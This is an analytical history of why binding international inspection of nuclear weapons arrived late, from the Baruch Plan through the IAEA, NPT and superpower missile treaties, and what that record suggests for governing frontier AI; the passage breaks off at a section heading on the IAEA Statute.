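# Why binding oversight of nuclear weapons came late, and what that implies for AI governance

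## What counts as binding oversight, and when it came

Most writers still use the definition of arms control that the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). As Vaynman quotes it in *Enemies in Agreement*, it covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to reduce "its scope and violence if it occurs", and to lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin reason, in a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants and in holding down the cost and risk of an arms race. The definition doesn't require fewer weapons, so it includes a hotline between two capitals and a treaty that freezes two arsenals at a very high level. *The Future of Arms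 Control*, a paper in the journal *Operations Research*, also leaves open whether armaments fall.

In 1945, some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs were already warning that other countries would build their own and that an arms race would result. The first American proposal for an international authority, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. States without nuclear weapons had no general duty to accept inspection until 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not open missile sites to each other's inspectors until 1988. The reasons for this delay in binding oversight matter again because researchers and officials now propose to govern advanced AI on the nuclear model. Whether that model is encouraging depends a good deal on what caused the delay.

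"Binding" here means legally obligatory for a state that has joined the agreement. A state can stay out, and it can usually leave. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests, whose text is in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. A binding rule is therefore weaker than a domestic law but stronger than a voluntary pledge, which a government can drop without notice.

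### Four levels of oversight

International oversight means that an outside body, or another state, has the right to check what a state does, beyond what that state reports about itself. Agreements differ widely in how much of it they contain. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from the years 1817 to 2021 into four levels:

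- **None.** The parties accept a rule, and the agreement contains no means of finding out whether they keep it. Nearly 40% of the agreements are of this kind.
- **Consultation.** A party that suspects another can raise its concern, but no binding mechanism follows.
- **Self-reporting.** States declare what they hold or do, and nobody verifies the declaration.
- **Independent verification.** An outside body has rights of access and can confirm or contradict what a state says.

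The scale needs two adjustments before it fits the nuclear treaties. First, "independent" has to mean independent of the state under inspection, because under the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow that allowed inspection, the inspectors came from the rival state, not a neutral body. Second, the scale has to account for monitoring by satellite. No inspector visited a missile site under the 1972 agreements, although Wan and colleagues count the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s among the achievements of an era of independent inspection. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines with its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. The agreements forbade both sides to interfere with this monitoring, and a joint commission heard complaints. This oversight was stronger than consultation but much weaker than a right of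 entry.

The scale does not rank agreements from bad to good, because monitoring costs money and, as Vaynman stresses, exposes information about the inspected state. An inspector who comes to count missiles may also learn where they are weakly defended. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told colleagues in 1988 that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded against the effect on America's own security. This is the transparency–security trade-off, which recurs throughout the nuclear record. Inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may leave the inspected state open to attack or pressure. States that have little reason to suspect each other can sensibly settle for self-reporting, because further monitoring would add expense and exposure but reveal little they need to know.

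Researchers disagree about what makes rivals accept the top level. Wan and colleagues hold that verification requires mutual trust when both sides are highly vulnerable. Vaynman argues that a government won't sign a deal if it is sure its adversary will cheat. If political upheaval on the other side makes it less sure, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with heavy monitoring in case the original suspicion was right. For those hoping for inspection of AI, the first account would imply building trust first, and the second would imply using a moment of uncertainty when it comes.

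### A limit is one thing, a right to inspect another

The 1963 test ban shows that a treaty can set a binding limit without providing any oversight. Its first article forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and it forbids underground explosions whose radioactive debris crosses a border. The remaining four articles deal with amendment, membership, duration and withdrawal, and the languages of the text. No article mentions inspection, reports or consultation.

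By contrast, the founding Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides for inspections but puts no limit on weapons. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and to any person whose job involves it. On paper, that is about as strong as inspection gets. But Article III confines inspection to materials, equipment and facilities that the agency has supplied or supervised, and to activities that states have asked it to check. A member that asked the agency for nothing could therefore build bombs from its own uranium in its own plants without violating the Statute.

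Claims that states "agreed to control" nuclear weapons in a given year often blur the distinction between accepting limits and accepting inspection. The distinction also matters for AI, where a government might accept a limit on what developers may build without letting foreigners check compliance, or might admit evaluators without accepting a limit.

### What inspectors would look at

Fissile material is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Making it is harder than designing a simple weapon. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the useful isotope, and a weapon normally needs a concentration near 90%. Uranium's two main isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1%. Plants today usually do this with long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium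 hardly exists in nature. A reactor produces it inside uranium fuel, and a heavily shielded chemical plant then has to extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes need large, specialised installations, although a bomb needs only a small amount of material. The IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

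Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, track nuclear material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how its analysts estimate the time a state would need to complete each possible route to weapon-usable material. Routes of two years or less fall in the shortest class. Inspection increases as the route gets shorter and the material more sensitive, with enrichment, reprocessing, separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium receiving the most.

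The same plants also serve power stations, so the technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces the agency's safeguards document of the 1960s, which describes peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. A centrifuge hall that makes reactor fuel can make bomb fuel if its owner runs the uranium through for longer. Inspectors can therefore rarely condemn a plant just because it exists, and have to establish what happens inside it.

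A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, for instance by launching missiles from submarines that the attacker cannot find. A government with this ability can tolerate a little cheating, since a few hidden missiles would not save the other side from retaliation. Inspectors are much more of a threat to a government that depends on a small force in secret locations, because they could learn where it is.

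Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. It is simple to estimate. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days, the training run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because training compute depends on physical machines that somebody has to buy, house and power, it is the closest thing AI has to fissile material as an object of inspection. But each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while anyone who holds a trained model's files can copy them at almost no cost. AI is also dual use, perhaps more thoroughly than nuclear technology. Wan and colleagues point out that a military can use a model built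 for logistics or surveillance to choose targets, and that developers of autonomous weapons can work on civilian hardware.

### The main steps and their dates

The table counts from 1945 to the year each step took effect, because a signature alone does not oblige anyone to admit an inspector. Years can pass between signature and entry into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991. The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving strategic weapons in four successor states, and the treaty did not enter into force until 5 December 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

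| Step | Took effect | Years since 1945 | Whom it bound | Level of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 1957 | 12 | Members that took the agency's help or asked for safeguards | Independent verification, for those items only |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom and states that joined them | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | 25 | All parties, with a duty to accept inspection only for those without nuclear weapons | Independent verification for states without the weapons, none required of the five with them |
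| SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | 27 | United States, Soviet Union | Consultation, plus protected satellite monitoring |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 | 43 | United States, Soviet Union | Verification by the other side, on site |
| START I | 1994 | 49 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Verification by the other side, on site |
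| Additional Protocol to IAEA safeguards | from 1997 | from 52 | Each state that brings one into force | Wider independent verification |

Some of these dates are simplifications, because the rules took effect at different times in different states. The NPT created a duty to accept safeguards in 1970, but inspection under it begins only when a state's own agreement with the IAEA takes effect. In June 2025, three parties without nuclear weapons still had no such agreement in force. The Additional Protocol widens the agency's access to information and places. The agency's board approved the model text in May 1997, but each state decides whether to adopt it. Australia's protocol took effect on 12 December 1997, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, while 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force in mid-2025.

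Counting from 1945 also exaggerates some of the lags. Most countries had no reactor or enrichment plant in 1950, so there was nothing to inspect. The count is fairer for the two superpowers, since both had bombs by 1949.

### Two readings of "late"

On one reading, governments saw the danger in 1945, but some obstacle delayed binding oversight for decades. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection after 25 years and the superpowers after 43. The INF Treaty let each side carry out short-notice inspections and, for thirteen years, continuously monitor the perimeter of one missile plant in the other's country, as Menzel describes. START I went further, and the Federation of American Scientists counts twelve types of on-site inspections and exhibitions under it. If this reading is right, the useful questions for AI are what the obstacle was and whether anyone can remove it sooner.

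On the other reading, full oversight of the nuclear powers never came. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021), a security think-tank in Washington, notes that the NPT does not require the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to accept comprehensive safeguards or to declare any nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have instead made voluntary offers that open selected facilities to the IAEA. Under the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, these states may choose which measures to accept, whereas a state with comprehensive safeguards that adopts the protocol must accept all of them.

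In 2025 the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian press account. For the five nuclear-weapon states, its conclusion covered only material under safeguards in selected facilities, which had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. A state that can choose what inspectors see and withdraw material from safeguards is hardly under the kind of oversight that applies to Japan or Brazil.

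The missile treaties are the best evidence against this second reading, because they put foreign inspectors on the superpowers' territory by legal right. But they covered missiles, launchers and bombers, and no treaty has ever entitled outsiders to count the warheads that Washington or Moscow keeps in storage. The treaties also did not last. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

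On their own, the dates fit the delay reading for states without nuclear weapons and the second reading for the five that have them. They don't show why the five held back. If governments refused inspection for reasons that later disappeared, such as a lack of satellites or a large gap between two arsenals, then the 43 years were a real delay, which might be shorter for a different technology. The outlook for AI is worse if they refused because a state with a decisive weapon has no interest in letting others see all of it. In that case, the countries that lead in AI would probably press inspection on those behind them and accept for themselves only checks they could trade with a rival and later abandon.

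## 1944–1949: plans for international control and their failure

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons. It had about seven at the end of that year, and no other country had any. The offer followed two years of proposals to place atomic energy under an international authority, which was then called "international control". The offer failed, and its failure is the earliest evidence on why the nuclear powers were reluctant to accept oversight and whether time could remove the obstacle.

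### From Bohr's warning to a plan in stages

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of nuclear weapons before any had been built. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944, set out his case in a memorandum in July, and met Franklin Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a history of these proposals, Bohr wanted Washington to tell Moscow about the bomb project and open negotiations, with a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He did not say who would inspect, in what order states would act, or what would happen to existing plants. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but the President had mostly come away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

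In September 1944, Vannevar Bush, head of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, and James Conant, president of Harvard, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They also warned that too much secrecy might start a race with the Soviet Union. They proposed sharing the science, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections.

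In December 1944 Stimson wanted the Soviets to make concessions, such as liberalising their rule at home, in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition and was proposing a simple covenant, under which the Soviets would refrain from atomic development while the West shared the peaceful uses and promised not to use the bomb. He offered no way to check that either side kept its promises. Some of those who heard him present the idea to the Cabinet thought he wanted to give Moscow the bomb.

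Bush was the first to put the steps in order, in a memorandum of November 1945 to James Byrnes, the Secretary of State. A United Nations agency would begin by spreading basic science and opening research to foreign scientists. A UN inspectorate would follow, and states would gradually disclose their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how. Only then would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes had favoured a harder line until he found that the bomb was not helping him bargain with the Soviets. In December he took a version of the plan to a conference in Moscow. His officials had loosened the sequence so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete, and when Byrnes presented the plan he left out key passages on the stages. This upset Harry Truman, who had been President since Roosevelt's death in April, and Byrnes had to restore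 them.

The Moscow conference did produce a forum, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, notes that the Soviet side had secured a provision in Moscow that made the commission answerable on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

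### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal authors distrusted inspection

Nobody had yet worked out how control would operate. Byrnes gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. Acheson relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, taught the other consultants the physics and drafted most of their report, which appeared in March 1946.

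The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, which was to let each country build its own nuclear plants, forbid bombs and send inspectors. Wu sets out their reasons. Because the technology is dual use, inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners meant to do with its product. To rule out diversion, they would have to follow the material through every stage from the mine onward, which would take a very large staff. The inspectors would need to know a fast-moving science as well as the people they were watching, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would sign up for police work. Having so many foreigners in a country's factories would also cause friction and be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

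The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also argued that if every country ran its own nuclear plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that this suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret programme. In the report's view, more inspectors would not remove that fear.

The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the UN to own and run all dangerous facilities, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium. If only the authority could mine uranium, a national uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose, and other states would learn of it early enough to react. The authority would do its own research, including research on weapons, so that no government could overtake it and good scientists would want to work there. It would also distribute its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would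 come out far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Inspectors would still survey ore, visit the "safe" reactors that countries ran under licence and look into suspected secret sites.

Two technical assumptions behind this plan were unsound. The consultants thought national reactors would be safe because they expected to "denature" the fuel by mixing in an isotope that would make it unusable in bombs and could not be removed chemically. They admitted that a state with a large, complex plant might reverse the process. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and a quarter of a century later Wu found that nobody had demonstrated it. The consultants also believed that rich uranium ore was rare enough for one body to control, but by the 1950s it had proved too plentiful for that, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales,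 2026). Even a successful agreement in 1946 would probably have needed a major revision within ten years.

Some members of Acheson's committee thought the consultants had played down inspection too much, including Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Another member, John McCloy, suggested that the plan might serve "to alter Russia's closed society". Acheson discouraged him, and no Soviet government of the period would have accepted inspection for that purpose.

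### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress and conservative opinion trusted, to present an American plan at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. His advisers were mostly bankers, with one mining engineer, and mining companies lobbied him against international ownership. His version gave the international authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium but let national or private owners keep mining under its rules. He also demanded free access for the authority's inspectors.

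Baruch's largest addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment. The consultants had said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history.

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and leave supervision for later. Joseph Nogee, a scholar of Soviet policy whom Wu quotes, did not consider this a plan at all, because he thought Soviet statements on the form of control were deliberately vague.

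| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns mines and plants | The authority owns mines and dangerous plants; countries run licensed "safe" reactors | The authority owns or manages dangerous plants; mines may stay in national or private hands under its control | No international ownership |
| Who inspects | The authority, within narrow limits | The authority, with free access | No inspectorate specified; a UN committee would study ways to ensure compliance |
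| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end of a staged transition | Once the authority is in place and control works | Within three months of the treaty |
| What punishment follows a violation | None specified | Swift penalties, possibly including atomic attack | Penalties under each state's own law |
| Whether the veto applies | Not addressed | Not to punishment | To all atomic matters |

Much of the public argument was about the veto, which allows any of the five permanent members to block a Security Council decision. Gromyko defended it as a foundation of the UN. Baruch told Americans so often that it must be removed, he left himself little room to compromise. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought he had picked the wrong issue. If a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war,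 and a veto would not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant.

That argument is convincing for punishment but less so for inspection. Gromyko wanted the veto to cover all atomic matters, and a government that could block an inquiry into one of its own factories might keep the others from discovering a violation.

### Who would go first

The order of steps was much harder to settle than the veto. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition. In July 1946 Wallace described the position to Truman as a card game (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe). The Soviet Union's two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The American cards were a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases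 over half the globe. Wallace wrote that Baruch was asking Moscow to show both its cards immediately, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

If a treaty on Baruch's terms had broken down halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs and factories and gained a survey of Soviet uranium. The Soviet Union would have had no bomb and would have lost the secrecy that made its progress hard to judge. Gromyko's terms put the United States at risk instead. It would have destroyed its bombs within three months, while a committee was still working out how to verify compliance, and a secret Soviet programme could have continued.

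Under the order Gromyko proposed, the United States would have lost less than its officials supposed, because it would have given up very few bombs and kept the plants and skills to make more. But hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the stockpile was. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the stockpile's true size in 1947.

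Smaller, simultaneous steps would have reduced the risk to both sides, and the overlapping stages of December 1945 were a move in that direction. But an even exchange was hard to arrange, because a country can rebuild a bomb it has destroyed but cannot make a mine secret again once foreigners have seen it.

The American government objected most to early disarmament. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and officials relied on the bomb to make up for the lost troops because the Soviet army in Europe was much larger. Congress was also suspicious, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Baruch came to think that he did not need to bargain because "we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Williams, 2005, *The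 Quick and the Dead*).

The Soviet government resisted inspection, which Gromyko told a UN committee in July 1946 could not be reconciled with the sovereignty of states. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu also quotes, thought that Moscow feared exposing its weakness even more than its police state. The country was in ruins, and Washington might have taken advantage if it had known how weak the Soviet Union was. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control body to be American in practice. Inspection also carried a military danger, because an enemy could use a list of atomic sites to choose targets. Political scientists later built a formal model of this transparency–security trade-off.

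### A monopoly of four years

American officials had little reason to trade away the monopoly if they expected it to last. Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union was three to four years from a bomb. From November 1945 Groves usually said twenty years, a figure that Conant called "highly unsafe".

Groves based his estimate mainly on the Soviet Union's uranium supply and on his low opinion of its industry. He believed that the country lacked good uranium ore and could not quickly learn to use poor ore. In December 1945 he claimed that the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and its partners bought up ore, controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. The buying was a state secret, and secrecy rules within the Manhattan Project also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing the point openly. As late as 1948 Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening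 Post* that comparing Soviet industry with America's was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his views strongly influenced Truman. Byrnes told Baruch that the Soviets did not know much about atomic energy. The evidence, according to a record that Wu cites, was that Conant had learned nothing about their work while he was in Russia.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies had helped, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Manhattan Project from Britain. The American government had also helped by publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb was made, in August 1945 with Groves's support. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Wu argued in 1972 that the report contained too little to help a rival, but Zaidi and Dafoe, who could draw on later research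 in Soviet history, judge that it was especially helpful. Money was less of an obstacle than Groves's remarks suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe report an estimate by the researcher Carl Shulman that the Soviet economy of 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

A better forecast might have made Washington keener to trade away its monopoly while it was still useful for bargaining, but it might also have made an attack more likely. During the monopoly, several well-known people in the United States and Britain argued for a preventive war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, including the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham called for subversion of the Soviet state and, if that failed, air strikes on military targets. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States bomb Soviet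 atomic facilities if Moscow refused an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, despite his pacifist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

Truman's government did not act on any of this. The public was tired of war, and planners expected the Soviet army to overrun Europe and parts of Asia in response. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Confidence that the American monopoly would last a long time also made the matter seem less pressing. Planners had too little intelligence on Soviet sites to know where to aim.

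International inspectors would have supplied some of that intelligence. The books by Burnham and Eliot came out too late to explain the Soviet refusal of 1946, but they make it easier to understand. That year, Baruch himself proposed sending in inspectors and threatening violators with atomic attack.

### The vote of December 1946 and the end of the talks

In August 1945, months before any American plan for international control reached him, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, according to David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. As Zaidi and Dafoe report it, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, similarly finds that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive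 effects or an arms race. He thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces, and he took "scientific exchange" to mean extracting what the Americans knew.

The cables complicate this picture somewhat. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov proposed that the Soviet Union call for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", and Stalin approved two days later. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Holloway does not think either man necessarily believed an agreement was possible, or even wanted one. In his reading, they needed a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan because they hoped to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly.

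The Atomic Energy Commission held the decisive vote at the end of December 1946, on a report that largely followed the American proposals. Ten countries voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe at one point place this vote in the Security Council, but Wu and the Wilson Center place it in the commission. The ten votes and two abstentions match the commission's twelve members, whereas the Council had only eleven. The abstentions did not defeat the report, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Council, which received it next, failed to agree and sent the subject back to the commission in March 1947.

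Baruch resigned after the vote, but the talks continued for nearly three more years. In its second report, in September 1947, the commission tried to address Soviet fears of foreign ownership. Under its proposal, the authority would hold nuclear material as a trustee for all the member states, and the treaty would set how plants and stockpiles were distributed among countries. The Soviet delegate voted against the report. Gromyko had already called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The commission declared a deadlock in its third report, in May 1948, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, about three months after the Soviet test.

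### Was there a chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. In their view, clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the negotiations. They think it would have taken a very different history, and they offer several versions of one:

- The Soviet Union might have settled for a junior place in the world. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that successors might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.
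- The two powers might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They might have been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Policymakers might have been far more alarmed by the prospect of an arms race.
- The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats.

Others think there was a better chance of agreement. Summerscales describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and argues that Baruch, by adding penalties and attacking the veto, turned a cooperative scheme into one they had to refuse. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but he also faulted Washington for leaving the matter to UN forums without real diplomatic power instead of taking it to Moscow at the highest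 level. Wu also criticises the American side for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed.

The Soviet evidence casts doubt on the idea that Baruch spoiled an agreement. Gromyko fiercely attacked international ownership, which was the core of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and which Baruch had already weakened. The report also had the United States give up its bombs last. Stalin's crash programme had begun seven months before the report appeared.

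Any real chance of international control probably came before Hiroshima, when Bohr wanted an official approach to Moscow. The Soviets were already spying on the American project, so an approach might have told Stalin little about the bomb. It could still have changed his view of American intentions, but no record can show whether it would have.

The historian Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), doubts that the American offer was serious and argues that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Craig and Radchenko think Moscow likewise put forward Gromyko's plan without expecting anyone to accept it. Maddock's reading fits the second half of 1946 well, and Zaidi and Dafoe accept that by the middle of that year Truman's administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for effect. It fits the spring less well, because Oppenheimer and his colleagues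 appear to have believed that their plan could work, and the State Department published it for public discussion.

Of the conditions that Zaidi and Dafoe list, nuclear parity is the most useful for understanding the later delay, because the United States and the Soviet Union eventually came close to it. They accepted limits on their weapons in 1972 but did not allow inspectors at missile sites until 1988. Parity therefore seems to have eased the American fear of disarming first well before anything overcame the Soviet objection to inspection.

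## 1949–1957: the arms race and a weak international agency

After the control talks stopped in November 1949, more countries got the bomb and the existing arsenals grew very fast. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States tested its first hydrogen device, which used a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. Such weapons can be several hundred times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded what Washington took for a hydrogen bomb. According to David Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997), it was a fission bomb boosted by fusion, and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in November 1955. Fischer, a South African, took part in the negotiations on the agency's Statute and then worked there for more than twenty years.

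The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Fischer puts its stockpile at 1,200 warheads in 1952 and 18,700 in 1960. The Soviet stockpile grew from 50 to 1,700 over the same eight years.

### Why abolition became harder to verify

To confirm that a country has given up all its bombs, inspectors need to know how much fissile material it has ever made. Their margin of error grows with the total. Suppose a country has produced highly enriched uranium containing half a tonne of uranium-235, and inspectors can reconstruct that figure to within 2%. They might miss 10 kilograms, which is less than half of what the IAEA's rule of thumb allows for one bomb. If the country has produced 50 tonnes, a 2% error is a tonne, enough for 40 bombs.

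An error of 2% would have been optimistic for the 1950s, since no outsider had watched the material being made and the only records belonged to the country under suspicion. Even at a plant whose owners cooperate, some material cannot be accounted for. In 1967 ten IAEA inspectors followed ten tons of spent fuel through a reprocessing plant in New York State, and the amount they could not account for came to just under 0.3%.

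Fischer writes that by 1953 American officials and their allies thought it too late to verify that neither superpower had a secret stock, and saw no point in further talk of nuclear disarmament. Some of them turned to measures that could work despite some cheating. In April 1952 Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, had appointed a disarmament panel under Oppenheimer. It proposed that the United States publish its production of fissile material, and that the two powers limit their arsenals and bomber fleets so that neither need fear a "sudden knockout blow". Forty hidden bombs would be much less of a threat to a country that had kept several hundred of its own than to one that had disarmed.

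Keeping the technology secret was not working either. Canada had a large research reactor by then, and Norway and the Netherlands, which had played no part in the Manhattan Project, started a joint reactor in 1951, which showed that they could produce plutonium. American companies had begun to worry about losing reactor sales to the British and the Canadians.

### Eisenhower's pool of material

Dwight Eisenhower became President in January 1953 and seems to have thought of pooling nuclear material that September. He presented the idea to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, in the speech now called "Atoms for Peace". The main nuclear powers would give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for peaceful uses. As contributions grew, both sides' military stocks would shrink until neither had enough for a knockout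 blow. Fischer, in *Looking back* (1987), adds that the plan also included an eventual freeze on new production, which the agency would monitor.

Much of the pool's appeal was that it could start without inspection, since an agency could weigh the material it received without entering the country that sent it. Eisenhower told the Assembly that his plan would avoid the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection. But without inspection, nobody could tell how much material a donor had kept or whether its factories were replacing what it gave. Equal contributions would also have taken a far larger share of the Soviet Union's stock than of the United States', because the Soviet stock was so much smaller.

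The pledges were very unequal. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match what others gave, the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms, and Britain offered 20. Most of the American uranium would probably have been low-enriched and useless for weapons. Even if all of it had been weapon-grade, it would have made about 200 bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew by almost that many warheads every month between 1952 and 1960.

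The Soviets at first dismissed the plan. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, wanted both sides to renounce nuclear weapons first and protested that the plan would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, doubted this, and his adviser Gerard Smith had to explain that Molotov was better informed on the technical point. Smith recalled that when the Soviets asked how Washington would stop the spread, the best answer the Americans had was that "ways could be found".

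US officials also gave different accounts of what the pool was for. In May 1954 Dulles handed Molotov a note stating that the proposal "was not intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons" (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). Two years later Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was still telling delegates that the agency would divert important amounts of material from bomb arsenals. Bernhard Bechhoefer and Eric Stein had both worked for the American side in the negotiations.

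There was little point in putting American material under international guard while Moscow refused to take part. In November 1954 the American ambassador to the UN suggested that the agency might serve as a clearing house for requests and leave the material with its owners. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and the Americans partly revived the pool. The Statute still contains clauses about storing fissile material. But the agency never became a bank, because many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly, so that they could decide who received American uranium, and because by 1957 there was a glut of the supposedly scarce material.

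### Bargaining over the Statute

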